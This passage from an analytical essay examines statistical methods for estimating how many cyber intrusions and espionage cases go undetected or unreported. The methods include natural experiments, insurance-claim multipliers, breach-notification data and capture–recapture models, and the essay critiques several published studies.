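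share exposed at other companies / share exposed at Andersen clients = (*f* × *c*) / *f* = *c*

The unknown *f* cancels out. For accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, the published figures imply 51 cases among the Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 among the others (4.9%). The second rate divided by the first is 0.34, so about a third of such misstatements normally come to light. For frauds that auditors exposed, the ratio is 0.29, based on only 21 cases. It is 0.47 for lawsuits over securities fraud and 0.52 for SEC accounting cases, but the researchers trust these less, because a new auditor would have no particular reason to uncover something like price-fixing.

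Their best estimate of *c*, which combines the first two measures, is 0.33, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The true number of frauds would then be about three times the known number. If the scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, the ratio overstates *c*, and the hidden share is larger.

If Andersen was a lax auditor with more dishonest clients, *f* wouldn't cancel out and the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues checked eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of more fraud among Andersen's clients. They also repeated the comparison for frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC cases, 1.12 for corrected accounts and 0.63 for lawsuits, and none differed significantly from one. The lawsuit ratio rests on 53 cases, so there could still be a real difference, but the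 ratio for corrected accounts rests on 450 and is reassuring.

### What would force intrusions into the open?

A comparable event for intrusions would have to single out companies for a reason unrelated to how often spies break into them, and reveal nearly all their past intrusions. It would also have to be unexpected, since spies who anticipated it could delete their traces and leave.

The SEC's SolarWinds letters came fairly close. In them, the SEC asked companies about Orion and about any other break-in by outsiders since October 2019 that had lasted more than 24 hours, whether or not it was material. A company that had installed an infected version had to answer the second question to qualify for the amnesty, although the amnesty didn't cover any other break-ins the company disclosed. A consultant to dozens of recipients told Bing and colleagues that "most companies have had unreported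 breaches since then".

Companies got these letters because of the network software they used, which probably has little to do with their willingness to disclose a breach. The investigation was confidential, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 300 of the companies had reported 240 other intrusions, 12 of which were already public, *s* would be about 5%. Even a published total would have been incomplete, since answering was voluntary and a frank answer could lead to a penalty. The SEC could still publish anonymous totals by type of attacker.

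Letters can reveal only what companies already know. To learn about undetected intrusions, a researcher would need an event that made companies search their networks, and the discovery of the Orion backdoor also did that. Staff looking for the Russian spies may have found older, unrelated intruders, while companies without Orion had less reason to look. Suppose 2% of companies in each group have an older espionage intrusion. If the companies with Orion find all of theirs, and 0.4% of the other companies find one in the same period, dividing 0.4% by 2% gives the correct normal detection rate of 20%.

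The calculation depends heavily on how thorough the search was. If it found only half of the old intrusions, the same companies would show 1% against 0.4%, and the estimate would be 40%, twice the true rate. Auditors could go back through years of accounts that companies have to keep, but network logs often don't go back nearly that far, so a search for old intrusions could easily miss more than half.

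The sample would also have to be large. Dyck and colleagues had about seven auditor-exposed frauds among the 353 companies under scrutiny and 14 in the other group, just enough to establish a difference. If 2% of companies have an older espionage intrusion, searching 353 companies would find about seven cases at best.

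## Multiplying known cases by an estimated disclosure rate

An analyst without a list of a campaign's victims can still estimate the hidden total by comparing the public record with a smaller source, such as an insurer's claims files. The public record is large but incomplete, while the analyst believes the smaller source is complete for the organisations it covers.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for a year and receives 20 claims for intrusions, a rate of 2%. The public record for the same year shows 60 intrusions among 100,000 similar companies, a rate of 0.06%. The public rate is 3% of the insurer's rate, so about 3% of intrusions seem to become public. Multiplying the 60 public intrusions by 1/0.03, or about 33, gives an estimated total of 2,000.

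### What the comparison measures

The smaller source serves as a benchmark. Let *b* be the share of all compromises that reach it, and let *q* again be the share that become public. If companies in both sources suffer compromises equally often, then

estimated multiplier = benchmark rate / public rate = *b* / *q*

The true multiplier is 1/*q*, where *q* is the share of espionage cases that become public. The method estimates it as *b*/*q*, where *b* is the share that insurers hear of, so the estimate is correct only if insurers hear of every case. Suppose 5% of cases become public and insurers hear of 5%. The estimated multiplier is then one, which implies that every case is public when 95% are hidden. If insurers hear of only 2%, the multiplier is 0.4, and the estimated total is impossibly smaller than the number of public cases.

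Companies in the benchmark may also differ from the rest. Those that buy cyber insurance may be better protected than average because insurers set security conditions, or they may have bought it because they face more attacks. If they are compromised twice as often as other companies, the estimated multiplier is twice as high as it should be.

### Small shares and large errors

If the analyst knows only that between 2% and 10% of compromises become public, the multiplier is between 10 and 50, so 60 public cases could mean anywhere from 600 to 3,000 compromises. An eight-percentage-point error matters much less when the disclosure rate is high, because going from 40% to 48% only lowers the multiplier from 2.5 to 2.1.

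Using the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem. The middle share, 6%, gives a total of 1,000, but the midpoint between totals of 600 and 3,000 is 1,800. They differ because the same change in the share changes the total more when the share is low. The analyst should therefore report the range of totals along with any single figure.

Epidemiologists use the same division to estimate the size of groups that no census reaches. Fearon, Chabata and colleagues (2017), in *Sample Size Calculations for Population Size Estimation Studies Using Multiplier Methods*, planned such an estimate for female sex workers in Harare. Clinic records give the number of women who used a service, and a survey gives the share of all sex workers who used it. The relative error of the result is approximately

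(error of the total)² = (error of the count)² + (error of the share)²

In their example, 952 women used the clinic in six months, or 6.3% of an assumed population of 15,000. If the planned survey of 1,500 women has three times the variance of a simple random sample, one of the values they considered, the formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 10,000 to 20,000. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the survey's estimate of the share who used the clinic. Counting only the 85 women who came in a single month would reduce the share to 0.6% and put the lower end of the interval below zero.

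For intrusions, the precision of the multiplier depends mainly on how many benchmark cases also became public. If 8 of 200 did, the share is 4%, with an exact 95% interval from about 1.7% to 7.7%, so the multiplier ranges from about 13 to 57. Collecting thousands more public cases from elsewhere would barely narrow that range.

An analyst can raise the share by starting from a fuller count, such as a government's total of confidential reports. Fearon and colleagues advise researchers to raise it by counting visits over a longer period, but this doesn't work for intrusions because new compromises add to the total as the period lengthens.

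Multiplying several uncertain factors together increases the uncertainty, as estimates of food poisoning show. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, scaled up laboratory-confirmed cases to allow for people who never saw a doctor or took a test. Their multipliers for missed diagnoses ran from 1.7 for invasive *Listeria*, which makes people severely ill, to 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, so a single multiplier for all food poisoning would be badly wrong for both.

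The estimate for *Clostridium perfringens* started with only 811 cases a year from reported outbreaks. That count was multiplied by 28.9 to account for illnesses missing from the outbreak reports, and by another 38.1, a figure borrowed from *Salmonella*, to account for missed diagnoses. The result was 889,000 illnesses a year, with a 90% interval from 19,300 to 3,090,000. Some of that width comes from the large variation in the number of outbreaks from year to year. An espionage estimate that borrows a disclosure rate from ransomware and a detection rate from another source has a similar structure, usually with poorer data.

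### Insurance claims and public incidents

In *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022) applied the method by comparing claims on more than 30,000 US cyber insurance policies with more than 100,000 publicly reported US incidents. They used a database of companies to work out how often incidents became public among companies of each size.

Most companies have no incident in a given year, so the researchers averaged over companies with similar revenue and fitted a smooth curve to each source. They then divided the height of the claims curve by the height of the public curve to get the multiplier, which they call the correction factor. It could exceed 100 for the smallest companies and was close to one for the largest, which the researchers describe as a roughly hundredfold difference in under-reporting.

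They then estimated how the factor varies by incident type and industry. Each figure below multiplies the factor for a company's revenue.

| Category | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.76 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 1.59 |
| Ransomware | 5.29 |
| Retail | 0.09 |
| Manufacturing | 0.86 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.20 |
| Finance and insurance | 1.49 |
| Wholesale | 4.20 |

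Ransomware is under-reported even though gangs often announce their attacks. Sangari and colleagues suggest this is because disclosure laws applied to stolen personal data but not to ransomware as such. The range for ransomware is wide, from 1.1 to 5.5. The low figure for hacking may not apply to hacking by spies, since disclosure laws cover little of what spies usually want.

Across companies of all sizes, Sangari and colleagues estimate that public databases contain about 3% of incidents.

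### Why 3% is the wrong figure for a large company

The 3% figure mostly reflects very small businesses. Most US companies have revenues below $1 million, and the public record misses nearly all of their incidents.

An average multiplier can mislead when disclosure rates differ by company size. In an invented example, public records list 60 incidents at small companies, where the multiplier is 55, and 40 at large ones, where it is one. The total is 3,340 incidents, so 3% are public. Applying the overall multiplier of 33 to the large companies would give more than 1,300 incidents instead of 40. Anyone who assumes that a technology company with billions in revenue discloses 3% of its intrusions makes the same mistake.

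The 3% may also be too low for small businesses, because the company database lists far more firms with fewer than 15 employees than the US census does. Counting too many firms in the denominator makes the public rate look lower, and the researchers acknowledge that this could exaggerate under-reporting.

But a factor near one shows only that large companies' claims and public incidents occur at similar rates, not that these companies disclose nearly everything. The claims and the public incidents may involve different intrusions. If 10 large companies make claims and 10 have public incidents, but only 3 appear in both groups, there were at least 17 incidents. Claims also exclude losses smaller than the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. Large companies usually accept large deductibles, so insurers may never hear about an intrusion that would be expensive for a smaller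 firm. This lowers *b* and moves the factor closer to one.

The estimate at the top of the range is also imprecise, because there are few very large companies and the estimate for a company with $1 billion in revenue averages over companies with revenues from about $32 million to $32 billion. When the researchers rebuilt the model on a held-out third of the data, the factor fell below one for companies with revenues above $100 million. They consider this a statistical anomaly.

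Their rate calculations might contribute to it. Their formula for claims divides by the number of policy-years, but their formula for public incidents divides only by the number of companies, although those incidents span decades. If they made no further adjustment for time, they overstated the yearly public rate, and all the revenue factors are too low.

### Do the corrections multiply?

The researchers had too little data to estimate a factor for each combination of revenue, industry and incident type. They assumed that the effects are separable, so that the factor for ransomware at a wholesaler is

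factor for its revenue × 5.29 × 4.20

or about 22 times the factor for its revenue alone. This is correct only if being a wholesaler has the same proportional effect on the reporting of every type of incident.

Multiplying separate adjustments for attack type and industry can give the wrong answer even when industry has no effect on reporting. Suppose that, in every industry, one in five ransomware attacks and all hacking incidents become public. Wholesalers suffer 80 ransomware attacks and 20 hacking incidents, while retailers suffer 20 and 80. The true multiplier for ransomware at a wholesaler is 5. But wholesalers seem to report a smaller share of their incidents because they suffer more ransomware, so adjusting for industry as well counts the ransomware effect twice and raises the multiplier to 8.3. For hacking at a retailer, the same procedure gives 0.71 when the true multiplier is 1.

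The actual results show signs of a similar problem. The factor for retail falls below one for companies with revenues above about $10 million, and Sangari and colleagues accept that separability may not hold there. For hacking at a large retailer, with a revenue factor of one, the factors multiply to about 0.07, which would mean about 14 public incidents for every one that occurred.

The researchers checked their model by fitting it to repeated samples from two-thirds of the data and comparing the results with the remaining third. Finance was above the predicted range and wholesale was below it, so the industry adjustments are not very stable. Such a check also can't detect incidents missing from the claims, because they would be absent from both parts of the data.

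### Breach letters in four states

Differences between state laws provide another benchmark. California's breach-notification law dates from 2003, and by 2014 all but three US states had similar laws. Twenty-two of them also required companies to notify the state's attorney general. In 2014, only California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published the letters that companies sent.

Bisogni and colleagues collected 430 of these letters from 2014 and compared them with the Identity Theft Resource Center's national list of known breaches. The letters accounted for about 40% of that list, although the four states had only 14% of US firms.

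This gives a rough estimate of how many notified breaches became public. For every 100 known breaches, 40 came from letters in the four states. If those states had 14% of all notified breaches, as they had of firms, the national total would be

40 / 0.14 = 286

On that assumption, about 35% of notified breaches became public nationally, and the multiplier is 2.9. Outside the four states, the share would be 24% (60 of 246).

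The calculation has a serious flaw that probably makes the 35% figure too low, because the duty to notify depends on where the customers live. A Texas retailer with customers in California has to notify California, so its letter is among the 40 even though the retailer isn't among the 14% of firms based in the four states. If half the letters came from companies based outside those states, companies in them would have had only 20 of the known breaches. The national total would then be 143, and 70% of notified breaches would have become public.

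### What the regression adds

Bisogni and colleagues also estimated how each legal provision affects the number of known breaches, using data from the District of Columbia and every state with a notification law except West Virginia. They counted breaches in 2014 and 2015 by sector and by the state where the company had its headquarters, and adjusted for the number of firms. They assumed that firms in a given sector suffer breaches equally often in every state, apart from differences that the model controls for, and so attributed the remaining differences in the counts to the laws.

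| Provision in state law | Effect on known breaches (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Attorney general receives and publishes letters | +43% (+7% to +93%) |
| Attorney general receives but doesn't publish them | +5% (−14% to +28%) |
| Companies must notify credit agencies | +34% (+11% to +61%) |
| Law caps the penalty for not notifying | −5% (−20% to +12%) |
| Customers can sue over a failure to notify | +13% (−6% to +35%) |
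| Companies needn't notify if they judge harm unlikely | −21% (−35% to −3%) |

Reporting to an official who keeps the report private made little measurable difference to the public count. The effect of telling credit agencies is harder to explain, but the researchers suggest that the agencies may pass the news on, or that their warnings make customers more likely to contact the press.

Because the effects multiply, a state with the exemption and neither of the two useful provisions would have about 2.4 times as many known breaches (1.43 × 1.34 / 0.79) if it adopted both provisions and dropped the exemption. Many states already had some of these provisions, so the predicted national increase is smaller. If every state had the strictest combination, the model predicts 1,264 known breaches in 2015 instead of 781. By that measure, 62% of the breaches that strict laws would reveal were already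 public, and the multiplier is 1.6.

The regression puts the effect of publication at only 43%. This is hard to reconcile with the simple comparison, which implies about four times as many known breaches per firm in the four states as elsewhere. Much of the gap probably comes from letters sent by companies based in other states. Those letters also make breaches public in states that publish nothing, so the regression may understate the effect of publication.

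The regression results are also less robust than they appear in the main table. When the researchers left out finance and general business, the sectors with the most companies operating in several states, the effect of publication fell to 28% and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect of the exemption disappeared. Adding household income to the full model improved its fit and reduced the effect of publication to 14%, which was also not significant. Only four states publish, and three of them (Maryland, New Hampshire and California) are rich, so there are too few to separate the effect of publication from that of wealth.

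The data give some support to the idea that small breaches are more likely to stay hidden. The median known breach was smallest in states where the attorney general published notification letters. It was 6,000 records in states that required notice to the attorney general but neither published the letters nor involved credit agencies. Larger breaches give more people a reason to call a journalist, so the public record leans towards them when letters aren't published.

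Even 1,264 may be far below the number of breaches that companies detect. Bisogni and colleagues note that Dutch organisations reported 2,300 breaches to their data-protection authority in the first three months of 2017. They suspect that organisations over-report when the authority keeps reports private. Dutch and American rules also differ, but the comparison shows that a count depends strongly on what the law requires organisations to report.

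More states have since published their records. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research that used attorney-general databases from eight states and found that larger breaches took longer to surface. A researcher who compares these databases with press reports too early will therefore miss a larger share of large breaches than of small ones.

### Espionage in the benchmarks

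These multipliers differ so much partly because they estimate different totals.

| Benchmark | Multiplier | Total that it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| State-law regression | 1.6 | Breaches that strict notification laws would make public |
| Letters in four states | 2.9 | Breaches that companies notified to customers |
| Insurance claims, all companies | About 33 | Incidents that lead to claims |
| Insurance claims, large companies | About 1 | Incidents that lead to claims |

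None of these totals includes much espionage, because its victims rarely have a quantifiable loss to claim for. Sangari and colleagues have no category for espionage, so any espionage claims are mixed in with those for hacking or social engineering.

Notification laws typically cover names combined with details such as social security or bank account numbers, and many states add medical data. Spies therefore trigger notification letters mainly when they copy personnel or customer files. Bisogni and colleagues sorted the letters by cause, using categories such as hacking, insiders and lost equipment. These categories don't separate spies from criminals, so the letter count can't provide a separate disclosure rate for espionage, even for the espionage cases it includes.

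If *b* is a few per cent for espionage, the ratio *b*/*q* is almost useless for estimating the true multiplier. A better benchmark would be a set of organisations whose networks a trusted investigator had searched for spies, whether or not the organisations had reported anything. Disclosure rates from exposed campaigns such as SolarWinds come closer to this benchmark than insurance claims do, but they apply only to campaigns that somebody discovered.

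### How Australia costed espionage

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage*, published in July 2025, estimates that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. The institute prepared the report for the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency, and had access to classified assessments. The institute did not start from public cases or apply a multiplier for undetected ones.

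For attacks on businesses, it calculated

businesses × share with an incident × share due to states × share harmed × cost per case

The first share comes from a national business survey for the year to June 2022. The institute left out businesses that reported scams or fraud and adjusted the rest for industry and size. It then multiplied the share of businesses that had an incident by Verizon's figure for the share of breaches due to espionage in each industry. For large manufacturers, 17.2% had an incident and 20% of incidents count as espionage, so about 3.4% suffered a state-backed incident in a year. For large mining companies, the figures are 21.5% and 55%, which gives about 12%.

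Like any survey of victims, this one misses intrusions that companies haven't noticed. Verizon's figures also cover only known breaches, so they understate spies' share if spies escape detection more often than criminals do.

The estimate also depends heavily on the share of breaches attributed to espionage. Verizon puts that share at 17% worldwide but 34% in the Asia-Pacific region, which includes Australia. The institute appears to have used worldwide industry figures, and regional figures might have roughly doubled this part of the estimate.

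The institute did allow for unreported cases when it estimated the cost of insiders, such as employees who pass secrets to a foreign state. It estimated that 21.6% of businesses had a malicious insider, and experts judged that 2% of these cases, reported or not, involved espionage. That gave a cost of A$324.8 million. A lower estimate, based only on cases reported to intelligence agencies, was A$266.6 million. If the average cost per case was the same in both estimates, the multiplier from reported to all cases was only 1.2. Businesses would then be reporting more than 80% of such cases, which is hard to believe given how seldom they report other intrusions. Doubling the experts' 2% figure would double the higher estimate.

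The institute found no credible estimate of how often research is stolen from universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies, so it used the rate at which journal editors encounter plagiarism. It took a rate of 2.5%, from the lower end of the results of a survey of nearly 400 editors, and estimated a loss of between A$413 million and A$628 million. Plagiarism is a weak guide to spying, because a foreign service that steals research has little reason to submit it to a journal.

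The Australian Institute of Criminology also assumes that the known cases of recent years reflect the usual pattern of espionage against Australia. This is like assuming Quetelet's constant ratio across types of espionage instead of across years. If some types are much harder to detect than others, the known cases will misrepresent both which industries spies target and how much they take.

The institute calls its total an underestimate, and the head of ASIO repeats this in the foreword. The direct losses it itemises come to at most A$4.1 billion. The rest covers prevention and response, along with losses to federal agencies, for which it gives no breakdown. Business losses from cyber incidents and stolen intellectual property account for up to A$3.1 billion of the itemised total. If companies had noticed only half of such cases, and the unnoticed ones cost as much on average, these losses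 would rise to as much as A$6.2 billion.

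## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture uses the number of cases that appear on more than one list to estimate how many appear on none. It works with incomplete lists, whereas a multiplier needs a benchmark that includes nearly every case, and espionage has none. Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next.

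Both the method and the objections to it are old. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt, who used something similar to estimate London's population in 1661. Quetelet recommended it for censuses, then gave it up when a critic questioned its assumptions.

### Two lists

Suppose there are *N* compromises. One list contains *n*₁ of them, another contains *n*₂, and *m* are on both. If being on the first list makes no difference to a case's chance of being on the second, the second list should contain the same share of the first list's cases as of all cases:

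*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*

which gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Hajizada and Moore (2023), in *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, published counts that fit this formula but did not apply it. They found 7,809 companies that used the word "cyber" in annual reports to the SEC for 2017 to 2022, before Item 1.05 existed, and checked a random sample of 1,300 for descriptions of actual attacks. They compared the results with Hackmageddon, a volunteer project that collects press reports of attacks. The annual reports described 20 attacks and the press 11, with 5 in both. The formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 11 / 5 = 44 attacks.

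| | In the press | Not in the press |
|---|---|---|
| In annual reports | 5 | 15 |
| Not in annual reports | 6 | 18 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 26 attacks, so the estimate leaves 18 unseen. (In one place the paper puts the number in annual reports at 18 instead of 20, which would lower the total to about 40.)

With an overlap of only five, one match more or fewer changes the estimate considerably. Four matches would give a total of 55, and six would give 37. An approximate 95% interval for the number of unseen attacks is 5 to 65. Small overlaps also make the estimate too high on average, and Chapman's commonly used correction lowers it from 44 to 41. *Bias correction in multiple systems estimation* (2025) proposes a similar correction for more than two lists and reports notably different results when it is applied to data on homelessness in the Netherlands.

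Hajizada and Moore's wider data contain a larger overlap. Across all listed companies, Hackmageddon recorded 110 attacks, and the victims mentioned 46 of them in their annual reports. The researchers estimate that another 90 appeared only in annual reports, which brings the annual-report total to 136. The formula then gives 136 × 110 / 46, or about 325 attacks, with about 125 of them on neither list. The unseen share is 38%, close to the 41% from the sample.

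### Four assumptions

The formula requires a fixed population, correct matching, independent lists and equal chances of being listed.

A population is fixed if both lists draw on the same set of cases. If the press reports an attack on a company in December 2022 and the company describes it in an annual report that the researchers didn't search, the case is missing from one list only because of timing. This lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

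Matching errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If a researcher fails to recognise that two entries describe the same attack, the estimate is too high. If the researcher treats two different attacks on one company as the same attack, it is too low.

The assumption that every case has an equal chance of appearing on a list is the least realistic, because some intrusions are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 noisy compromises, each with a 60% chance of appearing on either list, and 50 stealthy ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each list has 35 cases, and 18.5 are on both. The formula gives 66 compromises instead of 100. If an analyst could separate the two groups, it would give 50 for each, which is why researchers often split their data by company size or type of attack. The formula also works if only one list gives every case the same chance, as a random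 inspection would.

The estimate does not include cases that have no chance of being listed. Hajizada and Moore also looked at the US health department's records, where publicly traded companies had reported 15 breaches of patient data. Six of these also appeared in the companies' SEC filings, which contained no others. The formula gives 15 × 6 / 6 = 15, which suggests that no breaches are missing. But a company that never noticed a breach could not have reported it to either regulator.

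### How dependence changes the total

Independence is easiest to examine with an odds ratio, *f*. It is the odds that the press reports an attack the company disclosed, divided by the odds that the press reports one the company did not disclose. If *u* is the number of unseen attacks in Hajizada and Moore's sample, then

*f* = (5 × *u*) / (15 × 6)

so *u* = 18*f*. Independence means that *f* is one.

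| Odds ratio *f* | Unseen attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 35 |
| 1 | 18 | 44 |
| 3 | 54 | 80 |
| 10 | 180 | 206 |

For these lists, *f* is probably above one, because reporters read company filings, companies have little reason to hide an attack already in the news, and serious attacks are more likely to appear on both lists. The estimate of 44 is therefore probably too low.

Appearing on one list can also make a case less likely to appear on another. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, gives the example of two hospitals, where a patient seen at one is less likely to go to the other. Rival incident-response firms are similar, since a victim usually hires only one. Their client lists would hardly overlap, so the formula would greatly overestimate the total even if the two firms together had seen every case.

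The overlap also differs by type of attack. In Hajizada and Moore's data, 59% of the ransomware cases were in both sources. The category nearest to espionage is "other intrusions", which were neither ransomware nor data breaches, and 2 of those 13 were in both. The match isn't exact, because the researchers may have classed intrusions in which spies copied files as data breaches.

The published counts imply that the press reported nine of the 13 and that two of those nine also appeared in annual reports. The other four came only from the sampled annual reports, which scales up to about 24 across all companies. The formula then gives 24 × 7 / 2 = 84 unseen intrusions of this type. That is two-thirds of the 125 unseen attacks estimated for all types, although these intrusions make up only a tenth of the recorded attacks. One match fewer would give 192 and one more would give 48, so the estimate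 is unreliable. Still, it is a warning that the unseen share can be much larger for quieter attacks than a total for all attacks suggests.

### Three lists of Dutch ransomware attacks

With three lists, an analyst can allow for some dependence between them instead of assuming there is none. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) did this for Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. It matched cases by company name, size and date across police reports, the files of the leading Dutch incident-response firm, and the leak sites on which gangs name victims who refuse to pay.

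| Lists on which the attack appears | Large companies (over 250 staff) | Medium (51–250) | Small (up to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Incident response only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and incident response | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Incident response and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total seen | 57 | 88 | 332 |

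For large companies, the police list has 48 attacks, the response firm's 11 and the leak sites 19. The two-list formula gives a different total for each pair:

- police and leak sites: 48 × 19 / 10 = 91
- incident response and leak sites: 11 × 19 / 3 = 70
- police and incident response: 48 × 11 / 10 = 53

The last figure is impossible, because the three lists already contain 57 attacks. Ten of the response firm's 11 large clients also went to the police, so the firm's list and the police list aren't independent. Perhaps the firm advised its clients to report the attacks, or perhaps companies that hire specialists also tend to report crimes.

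A log-linear model handles such dependence by giving the logarithm of each expected count as a sum:

log(expected count) = constant + a term for each list the case is on + a term for each pair of lists it is on

A positive pair term means that the two lists share more cases than they would by chance. Attacks on no list have only the constant, so the model's estimate of them is e raised to that constant. Three lists give seven observed counts. The constant, three list terms and three pair terms also make seven, which leaves nothing to estimate an eighth term for all three lists together. The analyst has to assume that it is zero. In other words, the odds ratio between two lists must be the same for cases on the third list as for cases not on it. The unseen number is then

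(product of the three counts on one list only × count on all three) / (product of the three counts on exactly two)

For large companies, this gives (30 × 0 × 8 × 2) / (8 × 8 × 1) = 0, because no case was on the response firm's list alone. For medium companies, the formula divides by zero, so the estimate is infinite. For small companies, it gives about 33,000. The data are too sparse for the full model.

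### A total reported as the unseen part

Meurs and colleagues therefore used a simpler model that shares some terms across company sizes and has no pair term for police and leak sites. They estimate 81 unseen attacks on large companies, with a 95% interval from 55 to 123. Adding the 57 seen attacks gives a total of about 138.

The published counts don't support that addition, because the 81 appears to be the total, including the 57 attacks already seen. One of the paper's alternative models, which can be checked by hand, assumes that a company's chance of reporting to the police depends only on its size. Of the 27 attacks on large companies that appeared on either of the other lists, 18 (two-thirds) were also in police records. The 30 attacks known only to the police should then be two-thirds of all those missing from the other lists, which leaves 15 unseen and a total of 72. The paper, however,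 gives 72 as the number unseen. Its figures for medium and small companies under this model, 111 and 1,182, are also totals. Fitting the researchers' preferred model to the same counts gives 24 unseen attacks on large companies and a total of 81.

| | Seen | Reported unseen | Reported total | Recalculated unseen | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57 | 81 | 138 | 24 | 81 |
| Medium | 88 | 131 | 219 | 43 | 131 |
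| Small | 332 | 2,373 | 2,705 | about 2,040 | about 2,370 |

The interval of 55 to 123 also seems to be for the total, although that would put its lower end just below the number already seen. Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable, and its reported interval is about 1,300 to 7,100.

Using the paper's total of 138 attacks on large companies, 48 (35%) were in police records. The abstract gives the share reported to the police as 41.4%, but that is the share on at least one of the three lists (57 of 138). With the recalculated total, 59% of attacks were in police records and 70% were on at least one list.

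The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Across six models, the paper's figure for unseen attacks on large companies runs from 72 to 169. If these figures are read as totals, they imply between 15 and 112 unseen attacks. The highest figure comes from adding a pair term for police and leak sites. This term is reasonable because a company that a gang has already named has less to lose by going to the police. Of two standard scores for comparing models, the Akaike criterion slightly favours including the term, while the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra terms more heavily, slightly favours leaving it out. Meurs and colleagues report that the highest figure falls to 81 when they exclude small companies. The published interval ends at 123, well below 169, because it allows for chance within one model but not for doubt about which model is right.

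### The comparison with a survey

Meurs and colleagues put a large company's yearly risk of an attack at 1.3%. This is less than half the 3.2% average from a survey by the Dutch statistics office, which found 4.0% in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022. Meurs and colleagues nevertheless say that their results closely match the survey. With the recalculated total, the risk falls to about 0.8%.

Dividing 55 to 123 attacks by about 2,600 large companies gives 2.1% to 4.7% over four years, or roughly 0.5% to 1.2% a year. Both of the survey's rates are above the yearly range. The paper treats them as a match because they lie within the four-year range.

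The survey would imply about 164 attacks on large companies in 2021 and 2022, twice the recalculated total for all four years. Meurs and colleagues suggest that the survey may include attempts and companies affected through someone else's system. It may also be the more accurate of the two. But its figures are hard to reconcile. In the survey, 48% of large victims said they had told the police, and at that rate the 48 police cases would imply only about 100 attacks over four years. Ransomware is the easiest kind of intrusion to count, yet the number for large Dutch companies is still uncertain by a factor of two or more.

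### What more data cannot settle

Collecting more cases would narrow the intervals but would not show which assumption about the unseen cases is right. In Hajizada and Moore's sample, every value of *f* fits the observed counts of 5, 15 and 6 perfectly, because changing *f* changes only the estimated number of unseen cases. Statisticians call this a failure of identification.

Even with a third list, the estimate depends on an assumption about how the lists are related. Suppose the odds ratio between police and response-firm cases is 6 for attacks that appear on leak sites and 2 for all others. The full three-list model assumes that the two ratios are equal, so it overestimates the unseen attacks by a factor of three, however much data it has. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common approaches. One is to assume that the highest-order interaction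 term is zero. The other is to measure every feature that affects a case's chance of being listed and assume that the lists are independent among cases with the same features.

Estimates of deaths in the Kosovo war show how much can depend on this choice. Four lists contain 4,400 civilians killed between March and June 1999. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) estimated the total under two assumptions. Assuming that two of the lists, both built from interviews with refugees, were independent of each other gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. The usual log-linear assumption gave 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. The researchers prefer the first assumption because the two groups of interviewers worked separately over similar areas. They argue that an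 analyst who can't justify any assumption for the data at hand should not produce an estimate.

It is sometimes possible to give a minimum instead. In the 1980s the statistician Anne Chao showed that, if cases differ in how easy they are to find, the unseen number is on average at least

(cases seen exactly once)² / (2 × cases seen exactly twice)

The cases that are hardest to find are more common among the unseen than among the seen, so a calculation from the seen ones falls short. This version suits many lists of similar reach. For three lists of different lengths, with *a*, *b* and *c* cases on one list only, the corresponding minimum is

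(*a* × *b* + *a* × *c* + *b* × *c*) / cases on exactly two lists

For large Dutch companies, the bound is (0 + 240 + 0) / 17, or about 14 unseen attacks, which brings the total to 71. For medium companies, it is 27 unseen attacks, which brings the total to 115. With only two lists, the bound is the same as the ordinary formula, so the 18 unseen attacks in Hajizada and Moore's sample are also a minimum, apart from sampling error. The bound fails if being on one list keeps an attack off another, as it would with the lists of rival response firms, or if analysts often fail to recognize the same attack on different lists.

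### The dispute over modern slavery

Britain has used capture–recapture to estimate the scale of a hidden crime. *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014), written by the Home Office's chief scientific adviser and published by the department, started from 2,744 potential victims on lists kept by police forces, charities, local authorities and others, and estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in all. Silverman called the findings tentative. They became part of the case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015, and statisticians have argued about the estimate since it was published.

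Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, criticized how Silverman chose the model. Silverman started with a model that treated the lists as independent, then added terms for pairs of lists one at a time, keeping those that were statistically significant. For five lists, this gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with an interval from 9,889 to 13,063. Whitehead and colleagues started with all the terms for pairs and triples of lists and removed the least useful, which gave an estimate of 5,552 victims, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485. Both procedures are standard, but their intervals don't overlap.

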